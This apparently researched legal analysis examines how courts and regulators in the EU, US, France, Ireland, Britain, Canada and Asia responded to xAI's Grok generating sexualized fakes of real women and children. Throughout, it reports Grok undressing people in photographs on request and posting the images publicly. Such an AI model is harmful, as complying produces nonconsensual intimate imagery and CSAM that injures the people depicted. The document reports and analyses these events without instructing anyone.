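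Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, says the ruling has worldwide effect. Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so the only safe way to protect Dutch residents is for it not to undress anyone in images. The order itself protects only people in the Netherlands, but Offlimits is mostly right in practice, because blocking Dutch users would not stop an American from uploading a Dutch woman's picture. The ruling is provisional because the judge decided the case in a fast procedure for urgent matters, and a full trial or an appeal could end differently.

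### Compensation for a defective product

The injunction protects people from future images but does not compensate those whom Grok has already undressed. They may soon find it easier to claim compensation in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

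Software is a product under the directive, including AI that runs on the company's own computers. American courts still disagree on whether it is. Liability is strict, but the victim must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive compensates victims only for death, physical injury, medically recognized damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not compensate a violation of privacy by itself, so a victim who suffers humiliation but no diagnosable illness has no claim under it.

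#### How the burden of proof can shift

A victim normally has no way to examine xAI's software. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. The court must presume a defect if

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

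The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

#### One victim's claim

Suppose a woman in Spain posts a holiday photograph on X in February 2027. A stranger asks a version of Grok released that January to undress her, and Grok publishes a realistic nude. She develops an anxiety disorder, which a psychiatrist diagnoses. Her treatment costs €4,000, she loses €6,000 in wages, and a Spanish court values her suffering at €20,000.

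She can sue even though she never used Grok, because the directive protects anyone whom a defective product injures. To show the defect, she could argue that Grok breaks the AI Act's ban. The court would probably treat the ban as a mandatory safety rule, but one picture would not prove that Grok lacked adequate safeguards. She would need to show that other users could get the same result, perhaps through tests with volunteers or records that the court orders xAI to disclose. If she shows this, xAI has to disprove the defect. The court can then also presume that the defect caused her illness, if her illness is typical of what such a defect causes.

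xAI would surely blame the stranger. The directive does not let a company reduce what it owes because someone else also contributed to the harm. xAI would owe her the full €30,000 and could then try to recover some of it from the stranger. In California, by contrast, it might have to pay only its own share of the damages for distress.

Her claim would be harder if xAI had released that version of Grok before 9 December 2026, because the old 1985 rules did not clearly cover software. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and AI companies update their products often, so courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

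If Grok had put her in a bikini instead, she could not rely on the AI Act's ban and would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect an image editor to refuse such requests from strangers. If she had been humiliated but not ill, she would have to claim under the GDPR, which covers distress without a diagnosis. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, but she would still have to prove she suffered some.

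## Can a company or its managers be prosecuted for what a chatbot makes?

Prosecutors can charge companies and managers as well as users, but none appears to have charged the developer of a general-purpose assistant over sexual images the assistant generated. The main difficulty is proving what anyone at the company knew. If a man asks a chatbot to sexualize a photograph of a 14-year-old girl and it does so within seconds, he knows what he asked for, but nobody at the company has seen the request or the picture.

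French prosecutors have come closest to charging a developer. In May 2026 they asked investigating judges to place Musk, three companies and X's former chief executive under formal investigation, a step that comes well before any trial.

### What American federal law punishes

Under federal law, an altered photograph of an identifiable child is child pornography if the child appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Such conduct covers sexual acts and a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, so most pictures of children in ordinary swimwear don't meet the definition.

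| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Longest sentence for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Using a child to produce an image | The defendant got a real child to take part in sexually explicit conduct in order to make the image | 30 years |
| Altering a child's photograph | The defendant knowingly made the image and intended to distribute it, or knowingly distributed it | 15 years |
| Distributing or receiving | The defendant did so knowingly | 20 years |
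| Possessing | The defendant did so knowingly | 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 |

The first crime is hard to apply to Grok, because a girl whose school photograph someone alters has not taken part in any sexual conduct. The second is much easier to apply. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can fine it up to $500,000 per felony, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

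*United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) concerned a dealer who sold tapes of an underage performer. The Supreme Court held that "knowingly" requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew both that the material was sexually explicit and that the performer was a minor. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a shop that developed a customer's film and returned it without looking could be guilty.

xAI could compare itself to that shop, but its own software made the pictures, and the company says it now screens every one. If a classifier rated an image as probable CSAM and Grok posted it anyway, prosecutors could argue that xAI knew what it was publishing. No court appears to have decided whether a score that no employee has read counts as knowledge.

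Possession raises a similar problem if xAI trained Grok on abuse images, as a survivor alleges in her suit against the company. Federal law counts stored data as an image if a computer can convert it into one. A prosecutor might argue that a model able to reproduce a training picture contains that picture, but the argument is untested. The prosecutor would also have to show that someone at xAI knew the pictures were there.

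#### Why Section 230 does not help

Section 230 expressly does not affect the enforcement of federal criminal law, including the chapter on the sexual exploitation of children. xAI therefore could not invoke it in a federal prosecution by arguing that its users had provided the pictures.

Section 230 restricts state prosecutors more than federal ones. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss state pimping charges against the people who ran Backpage, a classified advertising site. Federal prosecutors then brought their own case, and in 2018 the company and its chief executive pleaded guilty. Backpage's staff had edited advertisements to hide that they were for sex, which made knowledge far easier to prove than it would be when software generates images that no employee sees.

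### Charges against users, and Florida's investigation of OpenAI

American prosecutors have so far charged people who used AI tools. In 2023 a court sentenced a psychiatrist in North Carolina to 40 years for crimes that included using a web-based AI program to turn pictures of clothed minors into CSAM. In 2024 federal prosecutors accused a soldier in Alaska of using online AI chatbots to make sexual images of children he knew. It is unclear whether those chatbots were general-purpose assistants.

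xAI claims that its reports led to at least 244 arrests in 2026, which is the main publicly available number for Grok. The company has not said how many of those people made images with Grok and how many uploaded existing files to X, and the number counts arrests, not convictions. xAI's suits against its users are civil cases, so they cannot end in a conviction. Convicting a user would not clear the company, because an accomplice can be guilty of the same crime.

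Florida is testing that idea against OpenAI. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had helped the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", Uthmeier said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

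ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI had the required state of mind. They have subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. The investigation was still open on 1 June, when Florida also brought a civil suit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because this is a state investigation, OpenAI could raise Section 230 against any charges, though it would have to argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's answers.

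### The Paris inquiry

The French case began a year before the surge in Grok's images. On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints that someone had manipulated X's algorithm for foreign interference. By July the unit had assigned the inquiry to the gendarmerie, a national police force. Parquet de Paris (2025), a statement from the prosecutor's office, shows that the inquiry covered individuals as well as the company.

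Prosecutors added complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM in November 2025, also before the surge. According to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*, prosecutors said X had replaced the child-protection tool SAFER with its own. X's reports to the American national center then fell by 81.4% between June and October. The CSAM allegation therefore started with how well X detected such material rather than with Grok's ability to make it. The fall could mean X was missing more abuse, but reports also drop when a company sends fewer duplicates or false alarms.

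On 2 January 2026 French ministers reported Grok's sexual images to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal". Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, complained the same day. Prosecutors added the images to the existing inquiry and said the offense carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. French law multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies, so X would owe at most

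5 × €60,000 = €300,000

for one such offense. That is trivial beside a DSA fine. Criminal law matters more to X because prosecutors can search its offices and pursue its managers personally.

#### The search and the summonses

Gendarmes searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. DDG, a French law firm, writes that they were looking for data on content moderation, technical information about recommendations, material on Grok and internal documents about how the company made decisions. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that X called the accusations "baseless" and the raid "staged", and that Musk called the raid a "political attack".

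The prosecutor's statement that day, Parquet de Paris (2026), listed seven alleged offenses:

- complicity in possessing sexual images of minors;
- complicity in distributing such images as part of an organized group;
- sexual deepfakes;
- Holocaust denial;
- fraudulent extraction of data;
- interference with a data-processing system;
- running an illegal online platform.

Prosecutors alleged complicity in the two CSAM offenses but not in the deepfake offense, possibly because Grok's own account had posted the deepfakes.

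The prosecutors also invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. They described Musk as X's manager in practice and Yaccarino as its manager in law. They called their approach "constructive" and said they aimed to make X comply with French law. Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended, and the prosecutors noted the absences and said they could continue without them. Yaccarino has a good defense on the surge because she left five months before it, though users were already getting Grok to undress women in her last months there.

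#### The suspicion about X's value

In March Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected a financial motive, and the prosecutors confirmed the report. They told American authorities that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI before the planned stock market listing of their parent company, SpaceX. Salvioli, in *Musk and inflated valuations*, writes that the prosecutors had compared posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's image tools with a sharp rise in downloads of the app.

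If prosecutors could prove this, it would be strong evidence of intent, because a company that wanted the scandal could not easily blame its users for it. The evidence they have made public falls well short of proof. Musk promoted Grok constantly, so his posts would have coincided with any rise in downloads. The scandal also brought lawsuits and investigations, which normally make a company less attractive to investors.

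The prosecutors reported their suspicions to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on 17 March. A month later the Justice Department refused to help with the French investigation. In its letter, the department called the case "politically charged" and accused France of trying to regulate an American business through prosecution, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026). The refusal makes it much harder for investigators to obtain emails and records that xAI keeps in the United States.

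#### The latest step

On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors' list now has nine offenses, after they merged the two CSAM offenses and added three about personal data and private correspondence (Parquet de Paris, 2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. If any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect as formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

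A judge can place someone under formal investigation only on serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in a crime. This step is not a finding of guilt, and the judges may investigate for years before they order a trial or drop the case. They do not appear to have announced a decision on the request. In late August, extracts appeared from a book in which Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime unit, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). His lawyers may cite the book to support his complaint that the case is political.

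Brousse's unit previously led the investigation of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom police arrested near Paris in August 2024. Durov now faces preliminary charges of allowing crimes on the app, including the spread of CSAM. However, Telegram had been ignoring investigators' official requests, while X can point to the material it removes and reports. The Grok case also differs because it concerns material made by the chatbot, whereas Telegram's users supplied the illegal files themselves.

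### Ireland's 244 investigations

Irish police had about 200 investigations into Grok's images by mid-January and 244 by 3 March, about half of them involving CSAM. The match with xAI's count of arrests seems to be a coincidence. These cases began with reports of particular images, so they appear to concern mainly the people who requested or shared those images. The police's national cybercrime bureau has also confirmed an investigation into Grok. Its scope is unclear, and it appears to have led to no charge against X or xAI.

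Cases against users are easier to prove. Ireland's 2020 law on intimate images covers pictures that only purport to show someone's body, and a typed request is good evidence of what the user wanted. But 244 separate cases would do little to change the software, and some users may live beyond the reach of Irish police.

In *The Abuse Factory*, the Irish commentator Simon McGarr (2026) wants X's Irish subsidiary held to account, and compares it to a factory on a Dublin street that makes child abuse material for paying customers. Ireland's 1998 law on child pornography applies to companies, and a manager whose neglect led to a company's offense can also be guilty. Prosecutors would first have to show that the subsidiary knowingly produced or distributed the images. The subsidiary could reply that it only runs the platform in Europe and that xAI built and operates the model.

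### How prosecutors could prove that a company knew

#### Notice from complaints

Once a victim reports an image and an employee looks at it, the company knows what the image shows. If the company then leaves it online, prosecutors have a fairly direct case for knowing distribution. A large platform that knowingly and willfully fails to report CSAM also faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure.

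The company's defense is that it learned of the image only after Grok had made it, and that hearing about some illegal images does not mean it knew about every later one. Prompt removal would usually end the matter. Virginia and Oregon also cite information missing from xAI's reports to the national center, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026). Such gaps may suggest indifference, but they are not clearly a crime, because federal law leaves much of a report's content to the company's discretion.

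#### Willful blindness

A defendant cannot escape conviction by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed this rule from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the rule applies only if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

If xAI's managers believed that Grok was making CSAM and canceled a test so that nobody would have to report the results, that would satisfy both requirements. Merely failing to run a test probably would not, since American law does not require companies to search for CSAM. xAI's instruction that Grok should "assume good intent" when users ask for images of young women helps prosecutors somewhat. xAI would answer that its filters and its tens of thousands of reports show that it looks for abuse.

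#### Complicity

An accomplice must generally know about the crime and intend to help it succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely because it knew that the group responsible used its platform. Twitter had offered the group the same service as everyone else. xAI can argue that with Grok it offered everyone the same service too, and that its rules forbade sexual images of children.

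Prosecutors would answer that Twitter only carried the group's messages, while Grok performed the illegal act itself. That difference is important, but it shows how much Grok helped, not what anyone at xAI intended. French law also requires an accomplice to help knowingly. Quartz (2026) reports an allegation that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. Such knowledge would be easier to prove for images of adults in bikinis, which Musk joked about in public, than for CSAM.

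#### Corporate fault and managers

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad, American companies have been criminally liable for crimes their employees commit as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Grok is software, so when it makes an illegal picture, there may be no employee who committed the crime.

Prosecutors could try to add together what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. At xAI, one team might have known what users were requesting, and another might have known that the filters would let it through. Other courts have been reluctant to infer a guilty intention by combining what innocent employees knew. Another difficulty is that X's safety staff and xAI's engineers worked for separate companies for part of this period.

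French law is stricter on this point. A company is guilty only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offense on its behalf, which helps explain why the Paris prosecutors want to question the people who ran X.

CSAM crimes require knowledge, so a manager is not personally guilty just for being in charge. American courts do convict executives for some food and drug offenses they had the power to prevent, but those offenses do not require knowledge. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors from Grok. To contradict him, prosecutors would need a message, a test result or a witness showing he had been told. The documents gendarmes seized in February may contain such evidence, but without the Justice Department's help, French judges will struggle to obtain anything kept only in the United States.

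## How did Britain, Canada and Asian governments respond?

Several governments outside the United States and the European Union acted within about two weeks of the surge. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked access to Grok in January 2026. Britain opened an investigation into X that has not yet concluded. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the law, but he cannot fine them.

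### What Britain's Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines, publishers of pornography and services such as X, where users see each other's content. Since March 2025 X has had to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep people in Britain from encountering the most serious kinds, which include CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. It has also had to remove these kinds quickly once it knows about them. Ofcom, the media regulator, enforces the Act.

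These duties apply to pictures that Grok posts on X, but mostly not to pictures it makes in a private chat. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. For pornographic images, the provider must check users' ages, which keeps children from seeing the images but doesn't protect the women shown in them.

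| How someone makes a sexual image of a stranger | What the Act requires of the company |
|---|---|
| Asks Grok in a public reply on X | X must assess the risk, take proportionate precautions and quickly remove illegal images |
| Makes it privately in Grok's app, then posts it on X | X has the same duties once the image is on its platform, but they do not cover the making of it |
| Makes it privately in Grok's app and keeps it | Age checks if the image is pornographic, otherwise usually nothing |

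Even X's edit button could take users outside these rules. The button sent them to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). A man could therefore make a sexual picture of a woman from her post on X and download it without posting it there. Ofcom might still hold X responsible for the button, because the Act also requires a platform to manage the risk that people will use its service to commit serious offenses.

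### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It soon sent X legally binding demands for information. It also considered investigating xAI, but only over age checks for pornography, because it could not investigate Grok's separate app and website for creating illegal images. It does not appear to have opened a case against xAI.

In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, open pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making a finding. X's fix is the clearest change the investigation has produced so far, but Ofcom noted that the flaw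 was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

Almost eleven months after opening the investigation, Ofcom has not announced even a provisional decision. If it issues one, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Evidence from Canada suggests that X may be vulnerable in Britain over its risk assessments. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, Grok's earlier image model. It did not update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the newer model replaced Aurora. British law requires a different assessment, one that covers illegal content. If that assessment had the same gap, Ofcom could prove a breach without deciding how good X's filters should have been.

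### The Information Commissioner's investigations

On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened formal investigations of xAI and X's Irish company (ICO, 2026). It is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. As in the EU, data protection law also covers pictures that stay in a private chat, so the regulator can examine cases that Ofcom cannot.

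The maximum fine under British data protection law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office does not appear to have announced an outcome in either investigation.

### New offenses for users and toolmakers

It has been a crime in Britain since 6 February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) traces the offense to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Parliament passed the Act well before the surge, but the government brought the offense into force only after the worst of it. Users who requested such images around New Year could still be guilty of a crime if they shared them, because sharing was already illegal.

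British law treats a body part as exposed if it is covered only by underwear or visible through transparent clothing. That definition covers more of Grok's output than the American Take It Down Act does, but it probably still excludes images of people in ordinary bikinis.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offense of creating or distributing nudification tools, which use AI to generate fake intimate images. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that the Act creates a similar offense for tools that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that both offenses apply to companies as well as individuals.

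If courts read the nudification offense as Clyde & Co describes it, Grok probably falls outside it, because xAI designed Grok for many uses. The European Union's ban does cover general-purpose assistants if their forbidden output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the British Act takes effect. However, British acts often come into force in stages, and it is unclear whether this offense is in force yet.

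The Act also requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and to stop people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). American law sets the same deadline, but the British Act adds personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply.

Ofcom has also been tightening its rules for platforms. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it strengthened its requirements on CSAM (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Neither step gives Ofcom authority over images that stay in a private chat.

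### Bringing private chatbots under the Act

The Crime and Policing Act gave ministers the power to close that gap, and on 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use that power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how, rather than whether, to extend the Online Safety Act. They propose a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf among the services the consultation covers.

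Each provider would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood. The maximum fines would match those X faces. The department mainly argues for consistency, since two chatbots that pose a similar risk can currently face different rules depending on whether they search the internet or let users share their output.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Grok's app will therefore have operated for at least a year after the surge without a British duty to prevent illegal images. Ministers also have to decide how far companies must monitor private conversations. The department points out that chatbot conversations are private, one-to-one and often hours long, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to notice. That privacy also makes closer monitoring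 more intrusive for other users.

### Jess Asato's suit

Asato can sue xAI without waiting for a regulator to act. She filed her claim at London's High Court in June and set it out in detail in July, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). She wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted illegally, as well as the order against further images. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* quotes her lawyer as saying that "AI developers must answer for the way that they design their tools".

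xAI's written defense is dated 29 October, and no ruling on liability appears to have followed. Its argument that obvious fakes cannot invade anyone's privacy will probably be central. In a claim for misuse of private information, an English court first asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If so, it weighs that expectation against other people's freedom of expression.

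The Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false. This helps Asato, because xAI cannot win just by showing that the body in the pictures is not hers. But *McKennitt* concerned a book about a singer's private life, which readers would have taken as factual, so the judges did not have to consider a picture that everyone could see was invented.

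The data protection part of her claim depends less on whether viewers were fooled. xAI denies responsibility for what users typed, and it made much the same argument in Canada, where the privacy commissioner rejected it.

### Canada's finding against X and xAI

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened complaints against X and xAI on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. He applied PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, which covers foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to Canada. X had about 8.8 million daily users there and xAI about 1.3 million.

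#### The reasoning

The commissioner first decided that a sexualized fake is the personal information of the person it appears to show, even though it is false. A business generally needs express consent to use personal information if it is sensitive, if the use could seriously harm people, or if they would not expect the use, as when a stranger turns a vacation photograph they posted into a sexual image. He found that all three conditions applied.

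Neither company had a process for obtaining that consent. They argued that users were responsible for obtaining it, because users chose what to create and did so for personal or artistic purposes. Dufresne answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, and that they stated in their own privacy policies that they collected prompts, images and posts. The companies also made it possible to turn that information into sexual images.

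PIPEDA also limits businesses to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that an image generator serves a legitimate business purpose, but he did not accept that this purpose covers sexual fakes of people who have not agreed to them. In his view, the companies could have built strong safeguards before launch, at a comparable cost, and kept the benefits of image editing.

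He acknowledged that verifying everyone's consent might be impractical on a service as large as X. But the companies had created that difficulty by how they chose to build and release Grok, so it did not excuse them. If they could not check consent, they needed safeguards that effectively prevented the images. This is one of the most useful parts of the decision because it doesn't require software to detect consent.

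#### What the companies knew and did

X and xAI told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December, when they became aware that Grok was generating these images. This statement is stronger evidence of knowledge than the apology Grok's account posted the same day, and it shows that the companies knew before an xAI employee replied publicly on 1 January. They introduced their first technical restrictions on 8 January, eleven days after becoming aware, which Dufresne considered too slow.

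xAI had also considered some of the danger beforehand. Its privacy assessment mentioned that people could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. However, it rated the periodic generation of sexualized fakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. Nor did it separately assess Grok's account on X. xAI reasoned that the account only offered another way to use existing features. The commissioner disagreed, because a picture posted in a public thread does more damage than one that stays in a private chat.

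The companies blamed "adversarial users" who disguised their requests with harmless-sounding words. That was probably true of some images, but Reuters had found mostly short, everyday instructions. The commissioner considered the safeguards insufficient, given the scale of the abuse.

X reported that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Dufresne objected that X had not said how many violations there were before the changes. AI Forensics measured a much steeper fall, but it counted revealing images, whereas X counted only violations. xAI gave no figures on how well its changes to the separate app and website had worked. It said it had extended the January restrictions to them on 14 January, but CBS News was able to get revealing edits from the app twelve days later.

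#### The remedies

The commissioner made five recommendations. The companies disagreed with his conclusions but accepted four of them.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine until the companies show that their safeguards are sufficient | Refused as unwarranted |
| Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products | Accepted, though the companies said they already had such processes |
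| Provide an annual independent audit of the safeguards, with statistics | Accepted |
| Within six months, document regular monitoring for images that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
| Within three months, report progress on user warnings, complaint handling and assessments before release | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with evidence of how well their safeguards and removal processes work. If the commissioner publishes those statistics, they could help fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence about Grok. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December.

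In June Dufresne classified the complaint as well-founded but unresolved, because the companies had described new safeguards but had not shown that they worked. He "cannot impose fines or compel policy changes", according to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026). He could ask the Federal Court for a binding order, as his office did against Facebook in 2020, but that would require a new case, which might take years. In a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he said the investigation showed why privacy laws should include fines and binding orders.

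### Canada's "nearly nude" amendment

Canada's Parliament was already considering a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes when the surge began. Bill C-16 would have made it a crime to share, without consent, an image that showed a person nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. CFJC Today's *Federal bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes wouldn’t cover X images* (2026) reported that Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, warned in January that the bill "would not actually address the majority of the adult content" Grok had made.

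In the spring a House of Commons committee adopted a proposal by Conservative member Andrew Lawton to extend the bill to "nearly nude" deepfakes. It also added an explicit reference to AI software so that Parliament would not have to revisit the law to cover a new technology. Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that the governing Liberals supported the "nearly nude" wording, saying it responded to victims' needs and fitted recent court decisions. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the term was too vague.

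Fortin had a point, since people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. A court could reasonably decide that "nearly nude" covers a very small bikini but not a one-piece bathing suit, and much in between would be open to dispute. Still, the amendment brings the bill much closer to covering the pictures that caused the outcry.

Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party wanted to go further and cover pictures that place someone in a sexualized or humiliating context without full nudity. Her examples included transparent bathing suits and bodies covered in blood or bruises. She argued that her proposal closed a loophole, but the committee voted it down, according to the Canadian news site paNOW. Her version focused on what makes such a picture degrading, which a test based on clothing can miss. But courts would have found "humiliating" even harder to apply consistently than "nearly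 nude", and the term could have covered some political satire.

Committee members also approved a 48-hour deadline for removal and a higher maximum penalty for images that depict sexual assault. The bill then went to the Senate, where Senator Simons proposed in committee to change the definition of an intimate image again, according to a Senate transcript. It is unclear what final wording the Senate approved, or whether the bill has become law.

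### Three temporary blocks in Asia

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, two days before Ofcom opened its investigation. Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed.

| Country | Dates in January and February 2026 | Length | Why the government restored access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February | 22 days | X described steps to prevent misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 to 23 January | 12 days | X announced additional safety measures |
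| Philippines | 16 to 21 January | 5 days | xAI promised to remove specific tools |

The three governments relied on different laws. Indonesia used a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator acted under a general communications law that forbids obscene and indecent material. It had sent X and xAI formal notices earlier in January and judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines cited its 2009 law against child pornography and its 2012 cybercrime law. The child pornography law is a stronger basis for acting against images of children than for blocking a whole chatbot over images of adults.

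The Philippine government obtained the most specific promise, that xAI would remove certain tools to address child safety concerns. Malaysia accepted X's statement that it had added protections. Indonesia restored access on condition that it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

None of the three appears to have published a test showing that xAI kept its promises. Three days after Malaysia lifted its block, CBS News obtained revealing edits from Grok. The journalists did not test it from Malaysia, so the result does not prove that xAI broke its promise there, but it does show that a company's description of its safeguards was not enough reason to assume they worked.

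A national block does not protect local people from users abroad. Blocking Grok's website may also leave Grok's account on X available if X itself is not blocked.

### Japan's request and India's warning

Japan responded much more mildly. On 9 January its Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. The government said it might issue "administrative guidance" (formal but non-binding advice) under its AI Promotion Act, which relies on voluntary cooperation and has no penalties for misusing AI. When the minister, Kimi Onoda, described the meeting a week later, X had not replied.

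On 2 January, India's information technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images, and warned that X could lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it did not comply. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of parliament, had asked the ministry to review Grok's safety mechanisms. Indian officials later said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

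India's threat was stronger than Japan's because X depends on the protection for everything its users post, not just for Grok's pictures. But removing posts and accounts deals with images only after Grok has made them. The threat also has a legal weakness, because X may never have had that protection for the pictures if xAI's software created them.

### Speed, reach and observed effect

| Measure | Began in 2026 | Target | What it can force | Observed result |
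|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's notice | 2 January | X | Loss of protection for users' posts | X removed content and accounts |
| Japan's request | 9 January | X | Nothing | No reply within a week |
| Asian blocks | 10 to 16 January | Grok | Loss of access to a national market | Promises within 5 to 22 days, with no published test |
| Ofcom's investigation | 12 January | X | Fines and, through a court, a block | A repair to age checks, but no decision |
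| Canada's investigation | 15 January | X and xAI | Nothing without a court | A detailed finding in five months, and a promise of audits |
| Asato's suit | June | xAI | Damages and a court order | No ruling yet |

It is hard to tell from the timing how much any one of these measures changed Grok. xAI says it began refusing sexualized edits through Grok's account on 8 January, before any country had blocked the chatbot. X announced its worldwide ban on revealing edits on 14 January, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok and two days after Ofcom opened its case. The European Commission, the press and American officials were also pressing the company by then, and the blocks probably added to that pressure.

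The Philippine promise is easier to link to a block, since the government restored access after xAI made the promise. Canada's investigation was slower but revealed much more about how the companies had assessed the risk. It also led to a commitment to independent audits, which none of the governments that blocked Grok is known to have obtained.

### The objection that blocking cuts off lawful speech

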